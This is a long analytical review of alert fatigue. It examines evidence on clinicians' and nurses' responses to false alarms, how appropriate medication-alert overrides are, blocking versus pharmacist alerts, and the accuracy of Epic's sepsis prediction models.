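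The experiment is too small to show that false alerts leave sensitivity unharmed. Each person in the 86% group had only seven true alerts, so missing one more lowered that person's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Mean sensitivity was 69% in this group and 78% in the other, even though the medians were almost equal, and the statistical test (p = 0.098) doesn't rule out a real fall. An hour-long session also can't show how a year of such alerts affects an analyst.

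Layman and Roden describe another experiment, by Dutt and colleagues (2012), that comes closer to a proper test of desensitisation. Dutt and colleagues trained some people on alerts of which 52% were true and others on alerts of which 12% were true, then gave both groups the same set, of which 32% were true. The people trained on more true alerts caught more of the real threats and raised fewer false alarms. But the other group had also had fewer chances to learn what a real threat looks like, which would reduce their accuracy even if they remained fully attentive.

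### Rare targets

A person can check every alert and still fail to recognise a true one. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Similarly, an analyst who opens every alert could miss an attack after seeing hundreds of harmless alerts.

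Layman and Roden report that Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar effect with phishing emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. That may be why Layman and Roden saw no significant fall in sensitivity at 86%. The phishing result also suggests the effect is a greater danger in the security example, where about 1% of alerts are true, than in the hospital example.

This is closest to desensitisation, because a long run of harmless cases comes before the miss, but none of the three explanations covers it well. The person has neither refused to check nor run out of time, and may trust the system completely. A flagging system should partly counteract the effect, because it raises the share of real events among the cases a person examines from 2% to 14% in the hospital example and from 0.01% to 1% in the security example.

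### Nurses and bedside monitors

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital to see whether nurses responded more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. An alarm was non-actionable if it did not lead to treatment or a bedside consultation and should not have. When an alarm of a potentially critical type went off, they counted the patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours and timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window.

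| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, responses were slower at every level of exposure. On the general ward, the median response time hardly changed and was lowest in the group with the most alarms. But the slowest responses there became much slower. In the statistical model, the increase in response time was significant in both places.

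Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They chose nurses partly because the nurses' patients were setting off many alarms, and four of the 36 nurses said that being filmed made them respond faster. The result may also reflect reasonable judgment rather than a cry-wolf effect, because a child who moves around or has a loose sensor sets off many false alarms, and a nurse who knows this has good reason to take that child's next alarm less seriously.

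The researchers also did not show that nurses became slower to answer true alarms. They chose which alarms to time by type, and about 87% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward were non-actionable. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as evidence that the cry-wolf effect measurably slows responses to true events.

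Bonafide's group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours, which provided enough data to adjust for several influences on response time at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reported that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Recent exposure to non-actionable alarms did not affect response time.

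The nurses responded much faster when they had reason to think an alarm was serious. They answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. If the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, they responded in 5.5 minutes, compared with 10.7 minutes if not. They were slower when a family member was in the room, perhaps because someone was already watching the child. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that they answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. This average is uncertain because there were only 50 such alarms, but it is what we would expect if nurses were using reasonable judgement, and not if they had become less attentive to alarms in general.

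Workload also seems to have affected response times. Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, while those with more than two took 10.6 minutes, and response times grew slightly with each hour of a shift. Nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes, while the others took 8.8. The more experienced nurses might have become desensitised over years, which a two-hour count of alarms could not measure, or they might have learned which alarms could wait.

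For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), researchers watched nurses at work to find out how they decided whether to respond to alarms. According to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019), nurses who were outside the room when an alarm sounded went in to assess the child a third of the time, and otherwise judged that the alarm didn't warrant it. Common reasons for not going in were that the child was active, that the nurse had recently assessed the child, that a parent or medical team was present, or that the patient had already had many false alarms. Because of the last reason, exposure to false alarms would slow a nurse's response even if her attention were intact. But people don't always know why they ignored something, so their stated reasons are weaker evidence than the response times.

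Wickens and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers, using recordings of about 500 conflict alerts from five control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. This is correlational evidence against desensitisation in experienced professionals, but the finding may not apply to sepsis alerts. Controllers can check an alert against the aircraft on their radar display, while a doctor may have to visit the patient and wait for blood results.

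### Repeated alerts and the passage of time

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a notice that a patient was due a vaccine. To test for overload, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with different numbers of patients, visits and alerts per visit. To test for desensitisation, they followed six new reminders from the month of their launch.

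Clinicians with more patients or visits accepted about the same share of reminders as other clinicians. Across clinicians, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so any further fall would have been hard to detect.

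Ancker and colleagues interpret this as evidence for overload and against desensitisation, but the evidence for overload is ambiguous. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians accepted the same number of reminders however many they received, a rise from 3.2 to 4.2 would lower the accepted share by 24%, most of the 30% drop they found. Clinicians may have had time for only a fixed number, as overload suggests, or the extra reminders may have been less useful. The effect of repetition is also ambiguous. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode 88% of its repeats, which would be sensible if, for example, the patient had refused the vaccine.

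The evidence against desensitisation is limited too. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying much attention before the new ones arrived, in which case acceptance could start low and stay there. Ancker and colleagues also had no information on which overrides were appropriate, but they cite a chart review by Miller and colleagues (2011) in which experts judged overrides of interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. That is better evidence for overload, although it is still correlational and concerns one drug.

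Embi and Leonard did find that doctors became less responsive to alerts over time. For *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), they followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks as software alerted them to patients who might be able to join a clinical trial. The share of alerts that doctors responded to fell by 2.7% per period. Ancker and colleagues give the period as one week, while Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives two weeks and a starting rate of about 50%. Two weeks fits the results better, because Embi and Leonard found that the rate was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Starting from 50%, a fall of 2.7% every two weeks would leave a rate of about 31%, while a weekly fall would leave about 19%.

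Desensitisation would produce a gradual decline, but the study can't establish that repeated exposure caused this one. Embi and Leonard randomised whether doctors received alerts, but not how many they received. Over the 36 weeks, doctors may have considered most of their suitable patients, or learned that few wanted to join. Health Data Management's *Study* reported that referrals fell faster than responses, so doctors who kept answering the alerts were finding fewer patients to refer. This could be due to fatigue or to a smaller supply of suitable patients.

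Removing alerts can test this more directly, depending on what researchers measure afterwards. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports no significant change in prescribing after researchers removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month. The removed alerts had apparently had little effect on prescribing, but this result doesn't show whether doctors paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

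A lower override rate doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Removing alerts that pharmacists always overrode could account for the whole fall. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, if they respond to the rest as before.

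### Learned models and a better experiment

The studies above used simulated alerts, monitor alarms or reminders in health records, so they don't directly show how people respond to alerts from machine-learning models. A study of TREWS, a machine-learning model for sepsis, found that clinicians evaluated fewer alerts when they had recently received many, but more when they had recently used the tool. The effect of earlier alerts may therefore depend on whether people engaged with them or only received them.

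Newer systems can also attach a written explanation to each alert, which gives the person more to read. Conklin and colleagues consider a submarine crew member who must review such explanations while tracking other vessels. They propose estimating how busy the crew is from the submarine's depth, manoeuvres and nearby traffic, and holding back less important alerts at the busiest times. Their central claim is that these conditions predict worse human review, which would support the overload explanation if true. They have not tested this claim and call it "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

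To settle this question, an experiment would have to vary people's history of false alerts separately from their workload. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* is a useful starting point. It tested a wearable attention aid on a simulated ward, where each nurse received 30 alarms and five patient calls in each part of the experiment. Only three of the alarms were important, and the researchers timed the responses to those three.

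Investigators could adapt this by randomly assigning nurses to several weeks of mostly false or mostly true alarms. Everyone would then get the same mixture of alarms, with a light workload for half of each group and a heavy one for the rest. If nurses who had received mostly false alarms were slower even with a light workload, that would favour desensitisation over overload. To test whether slower responses reflect reasonable judgement, the investigators would also vary the current PPV and the time each check took. With three important alarms per session, they would need many nurses or repeated sessions.

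A hospital could run a less tightly controlled version with real patients by randomly assigning wards to a high or low alert threshold for a few weeks and then switching them. Investigators would time responses only to true alerts that scored above the higher threshold, since wards would receive those under either setting. If staff answered them more slowly under the lower threshold, the extra alerts would have caused the delay, but investigators would still need to measure workload and trust to find out why.

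## How often clinicians are right to override medication alerts

In most studies that assessed clinicians' overrides of medication alerts, most of the overrides were right. The proportion varies enormously between studies, partly because reviewers disagree about what makes an override right. When few alerts are important, clinicians can override most of the important ones even if most of their overrides are right.

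### How a prescribing system produces its alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against a knowledge base, a large collection of rules about drugs that hospitals often buy from a specialist company. The software looks for drugs on the patient's medication list that the rules say interact with the new one, and compares the new drug's ingredients with the allergies in the patient's record. It also compares the dose with a recommended maximum, which may depend on the patient's weight or kidney function. If a rule matches, the doctor sees an alert and usually has to respond before signing the order.

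A complete list of drug interactions will produce many unnecessary alerts. A patient on 10 drugs has 45 pairs that might interact (10 × 9 / 2), and a patient on 20 drugs has 190. The company that compiles the list has little reason to shorten it, because it may get the blame for an interaction it left out, while doctors have to deal with the unnecessary alerts. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* (CPOE is computerised physician order entry), the epidemiologist Brian Strom said that "very, very few" of the millions of drug interactions had proven clinical importance.

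Some alerts are mistaken. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) gives examples from intensive care at a large academic hospital. One patient's record of a heparin allergy included the saline the heparin came in, so the software flagged another drug in saline. In another case, somebody had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, so the software warned against the heart drug amiodarone. Doctors dismissed 48 allergy alerts as inaccurate, but staff corrected only one of the allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care, so the same false alerts could recur.

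Other alerts are accurate but make no difference to the patient. Reviewers in an emergency department considered only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026). The share may be higher for alerts in general, because the researchers chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode. Pharmaceutical Press also cites an American analysis of about 279,000 prescriptions that set off alerts. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug), or about one for every 700 prescriptions.

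Nearly all of this evidence concerns fixed rules, and only some of it carries over to learned models. Any flagging system tends to produce a high share of false alerts when the event it looks for is rare, and reviewers can judge overrides of a model's alerts in the same way. But the override rates may be quite different. A doctor who knows the patient can often dismiss an interaction alert in seconds, whereas a sepsis alert may require a visit to the bedside. A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so doctors can learn to recognise the mistake and the hospital can switch the rule off. A learned model's false alerts may have no obvious pattern, and the hospital may have to raise the threshold or retrain the model to get rid of them.

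### Override rates then and now

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a 2025 preprint by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed that has not yet passed peer review, found similar rates. It reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital.

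The override rate depends on the setting and on how researchers count. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) reported that prescribers whom researchers watched at work on three English cardiology wards overrode 69% of 199 alerts of all kinds.

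Computer logs can make doctors look more compliant than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, the emergency department study, reports that many doctors who changed an order after an alert later prescribed the original drug again. The study therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. A study that recorded only the first response would have counted these doctors as accepting the alert.

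### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of overrides and describes how researchers usually judge whether an override was appropriate. A group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses writes criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. Reviewers then apply the criteria to the patient's record and settle disagreements by discussion. Under one set of criteria for allergy alerts, for instance, an override was inappropriate if the patient really had the allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and doctors were not desensitising the patient to it.

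Researchers measure how well two reviewers agree with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Poly and colleagues found values between 0.79 and 0.97, which they call excellent. But kappa only measures whether reviewers apply the same criteria in the same way. Two teams with different criteria could each have a high kappa and still reach opposite conclusions about the same override.

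One team reviewed overrides in the intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and judged 82% of the drug interaction overrides appropriate. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* covered intensive care at the same hospital in an overlapping period, and its reviewers judged none of 15 interaction overrides appropriate. They counted an override as inappropriate if the drug combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in the alert, however rare. Their sample was also unusual because it included only alerts that doctors had dismissed as an "inaccurate warning". A doctor who gives that reason for an interaction alert is usually wrong, since the interaction is real even if it is unimportant.

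Two studies of outpatients in the Boston area disagree almost as much. The 2014 study by Nanji and colleagues covered more than 157,000 alerts. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports that clinicians overrode 52% of them and that 53% of the overrides were appropriate. For interaction alerts, however, Nanji and colleagues judged only 12% of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered interaction alerts from the same three years, and clinicians overrode them at about the same rate. Its reviewers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, even though they sampled only the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, which should have lowered the figure if heavy overriders are less careful. The reviewers' criteria for an appropriate override are a more likely reason for the gap than the clinicians' behaviour.

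The quality of the alerts matters too. This table compares Nanji and colleagues' outpatient results with the larger intensive care review at Brigham and Women's, using the figures that Poly and colleagues collected:

| Type of alert | Outpatients: override rate | Outpatients: appropriate overrides | Intensive care: override rate | Intensive care: appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
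| Interaction | 60% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 97% | 88% |
| Age | 79% | 39% | 2% | 14% |

Doctors in intensive care were usually right to override kidney alerts, but about half of those overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium, for which the hospital's previous system had raised no alerts. These electrolyte alerts were easy to override correctly because they should never have appeared. By contrast, doctors accepted nearly all of the age alerts, and the few overrides were mostly wrong. Removing a hospital's worst alerts may therefore lower the share of overrides that reviewers judge appropriate, even though the doctors' judgement is no worse.

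### Harm after an override

If overriding a relevant alert is dangerous, adverse drug events should be more common after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, using high-dose alerts from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's. Doctors overrode 1,418 of 1,525 alerts (93%). Reviewers judged 1,259 of these overrides (88.8%) appropriate, including all 262 for insulin infusions.

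Wong and colleagues report 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, and they conclude that inappropriate overrides carried about four times the risk. The numbers are too small to support this. The rates cover only overrides where the patient received the drug (20 inappropriate and 791 appropriate), so the rate of 5.0 reflects a single event. Fisher's exact test, which they used, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for these counts, but they report one below 0.001. Among all overrides, events were slightly less common after inappropriate overrides (1 in 159) than after appropriate ones (10 in 1,259).

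Their reviewers reportedly agreed in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.87. This is also puzzling, because 88% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.76 when reviewers choose between only two answers.

Patients received the drug after 13% of the inappropriate overrides, compared with 63% of the appropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other doctors may have caught many of the errors after the override.

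The larger review in the same units, which covered 2,448 overrides of several types of alert, provides better evidence of harm. When the patient received the drug, an adverse event followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. Because appropriate overrides were much more common, these rates imply that they preceded about three-quarters of the 56 events, so even perfect judgement about alerts would not have prevented most of them.

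The study's method may also explain part of the difference in risk. At least 36 of the 56 events were a prolonged QT interval, an electrical change in the heart that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The reviewers judged whether an override was appropriate partly by the patient's QT interval before the new drug. A patient whose interval was already long was probably more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and more likely to cross the limit for an adverse event, regardless of the drug's effect. The reviewers also rated 52 of the 56 events as only possibly caused by the drug.

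Poly and colleagues found five studies that examined adverse events. All five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides, but three came from Wong's group. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises one of these, which drew on more than 47,000 overrides and identified only seven adverse drug events. Harm seems more likely after an inappropriate override but still uncommon, and nobody has established how much of it the override causes.

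### Removing, ranking and refining alerts

The best evidence for removing low-value alerts comes from a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched, in random order, to a system that raised alerts only for drug combinations the researchers considered high-risk in intensive care. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). But only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the 12% combines the effect of removing low-value alerts in those five with the effect of introducing useful ones in the other four. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers published lists that other intensive care units can use, showing which combinations need alerts and which do not.

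It is harder to agree on which alerts to turn off for a whole hospital. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked doctors and pharmacists which common interaction alerts their hospital could safely turn off. They concluded that turning alerts off hospital-wide was problematic because doctors differed in their drug knowledge and departments differed in how they monitored patients. For example, an alert that is useless to a cardiologist, who checks the patient's heart rhythm anyway, might help a surgeon.

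In Wong and colleagues' study, about 30% of the overridden dose alerts concerned continuous infusions, and reviewers considered all but three of those 429 overrides appropriate. Two antibiotics and the painkiller acetaminophen accounted for 69 of the 159 inappropriate overrides. These results suggest the hospital could start by switching off most infusion alerts and redesigning the alerts for those three drugs. It had once tailored its alerts in this way, but lost the tailoring when it moved to a commercial system in 2015, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

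Another approach is to rank alerts by severity and interrupt doctors only for the most dangerous. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* cites research in which ranking interaction alerts made doctors more likely to accept them. But higher acceptance is weak evidence of better care, because removing the alerts that doctors always override will raise the acceptance rate automatically. Clinicians also override severe warnings. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of more than 611,000 allergy alerts at two American hospitals, where clinicians overrode up to 74% of warnings that concerned serious reactions and had a strong clinical basis.

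Software can also use more of the patient's data. For example, it could stop warning about potassium in a patient with kidney disease if a recent blood test showed that the patient needed it. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts based on laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, and interaction alerts did in 5 of 10. This fits the idea that patient data make alerts more useful, but the studies did not compare the two types directly, and most did not meet the review's quality criteria. Alerts also improved prescribing more often in the weaker, non-randomised studies (50 of 56) than in the randomised trials (8 of 13).

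A learned model could also predict which alerts doctors will override, so that the hospital can hide them. But an override log records what doctors did, which may not be what they should have done. In Wong and colleagues' data, a model that predicted an override every time would be right for about 93% of the dose alerts. If the hospital used that model to choose which alerts to hide, it would hide all of them, including the 159 that doctors had been wrong to dismiss. Developers could avoid this by training the model on reviewers' judgements, but those take a lot of work to collect and, as the Boston studies show, depend heavily on the criteria. A trial would have to measure how many dangerous orders reach patients as well as the override rate.

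### Pharmacists and hard stops

Hospitals can send an alert to a pharmacist instead of the doctor, or block the doctor from proceeding. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in which Strom and colleagues compared these two approaches at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that greatly increases the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin.

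The researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians into two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order. The researchers called this a nearly hard stop because the clinician could get round it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the second group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn about the risk of bleeding, as was already the hospital's policy.

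The block changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 equivalent cases (13.5%) in the pharmacist group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined. Clinicians may have become desensitised, but the 55 who encountered the block saw it only three or four times each on average, so they may instead have learned how to get round it.

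The university's ethics board ended the trial early because the block had delayed or prevented treatment in four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave the other group without it.

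The delays affected four of the 52 patients whose orders set off the block, or about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed these delays, because nobody had yet reviewed how many patients were harmed by taking both drugs. The trial's main measure couldn't settle this either, because it counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. Some patients do need both drugs, and Penn Medicine reports that about 300 a year at its hospitals still received them. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", for cases such as a pregnant woman whose doctor orders isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects.

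The low figure for pharmacists is not a fair test of sending alerts to them, because it would not have counted a pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes and persuaded the doctor to cancel the order. But pharmacists often don't know why the doctor wants the drug. At six American veterans' hospitals, doctors who overrode interaction alerts rarely gave a reason that helped the pharmacist checking the order. Sending alerts to pharmacists also shifts the burden to them, and they may override most of the alerts too.

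### What a high override rate shows

A high override rate means doctors rarely think an alert should change their order. That is a good reason to look for alerts to remove, since each one takes up doctors' time. But the rate doesn't measure whether doctors act on the alerts that matter, and a review that finds most overrides appropriate may not show this either.

Wong and colleagues' reviewers agreed with 89% of the overrides of dose alerts, but doctors still overrode most of the alerts they should have accepted. The reviewers found 159 alerts that doctors had been wrong to override, and doctors accepted only 107 alerts altogether. Even if all 107 deserved to be accepted, doctors overrode 159 of 266 relevant alerts, or 60%. If some of the accepted alerts were unnecessary, the share was even larger.

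The 60% figure depends on the reviewers' criteria. It is also consistent with any of the three explanations of why people ignore alerts, including reasonable judgement, since at most 17% of the alerts were relevant and a pharmacist could still catch a mistake. To find out how many relevant alerts doctors miss, reviewers would have to judge a sample of the accepted alerts as well as the overridden ones. A hospital that did this before and after removing alerts could tell whether doctors became more likely to act on the relevant alerts that remained.

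## Whether better sepsis prediction models reduce the problem

Better models reduce the number of false sepsis alerts, but most alerts are still false. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model has about twice the positive predictive value (PPV) of version 1 at the same sensitivity, yet it flags roughly three to seven patients without sepsis for every one with it. At some hospitals, clinicians respond to most sepsis alerts anyway. Those hospitals had fairly accurate models, but they had also carefully planned who would receive the alerts and how, and few studies can separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of this planning.

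### Why sepsis models raise so many alerts

About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and more than 250,000 of them die, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner* (2022). Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, cite an estimate that mortality rises by about 8% with each hour that treatment is delayed. A warning two hours early could therefore save lives if it reaches a doctor who hasn't already recognised the illness.

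The early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also appear in many patients without it, and no single test is conclusive. Researchers therefore identify cases afterwards from hospital records. Most of the studies below use the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and a worsening score for organ failure. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics.

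This makes the studies slightly circular. If an alert persuades a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. A septic patient whom nobody treated isn't counted as a case.

Epic's models calculate a new score for every patient every 15 minutes, so a ward with 30 patients produces 2,880 scores a day. If 4% of them wrongly exceed the threshold, the ward would have about 115 false alerts a day, or nearly five an hour. Because a patient's score changes little in 15 minutes, many of these would probably be repeat alerts for the same patient, which a hospital can silence.

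### Epic's first model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it only 63% of the time (an AUROC of 0.63), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

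At the researchers' alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. These counts imply that about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight to find one case. If they re-evaluated a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

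Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It recommended a higher threshold for doctors and ward nurses. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers' threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases at the low threshold and would have missed at least as many at a higher one. Changing the threshold also can't improve how well the model ranks patients, which is what its AUROC of 0.63 measures.

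The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from what look like the same patients. Epic said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The researchers complained that the model had caught sepsis missed by clinicians in only 7% of sepsis cases, and 183 is 7% of the 2,552 cases. With alerts in about 6,900 hospitalisations, that is one extra patient for every 38 flagged. If each flagged patient needed a single six-minute check, finding one extra patient would take just under four hours of staff time, which seems worthwhile for a disease this deadly. It would be much less worthwhile if staff had to repeat the check because the same patients kept setting off alerts.

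Epic had reported better accuracy from its own tests. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

A later study raised a more basic doubt about whether the model gave doctors any new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A doctor who orders an antibiotic usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises in response partly reflects that suspicion, and the resulting alert may be correct but useless to the doctor.

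*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in two Houston emergency departments, where version 1 interrupted doctors and nurses with a pop-up. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. The PPV, here the share of alerts that preceded sepsis by six hours or less, was only 7.6% based on the 550 true alerts used to calculate accuracy. The paper's timing analysis counts 1,126 true alerts in what seems to be the same group, which would put the PPV at about 16%. With either figure, doctors had good reason to think that a pop-up was wrong or late.

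### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022, Epic released version 2, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. For each one, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

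| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each visit once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Number needed to evaluate, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 performed better than version 1, which at the same sites had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and, at the same sensitivity, PPVs of 7% to 14%. A hospital that switched to version 2 could expect to flag about half as many patients for each sepsis case found. However, at least 74% of the patients flagged by version 2 did not have sepsis.

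MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet its PPV was lower than Oregon's, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

The thresholds differed even more. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss far too many cases.

In the bottom row of the table, a flagged score counts as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours. According to the study, a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case, but that range is the number of flagged scores per correct one. One septic patient can produce several correct scores, so without silencing, the number of flagged scores per patient found would be higher.

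The 60% sensitivity is also somewhat overstated. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if a patient has had no blood count, and the researchers left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases. If we count them as misses, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

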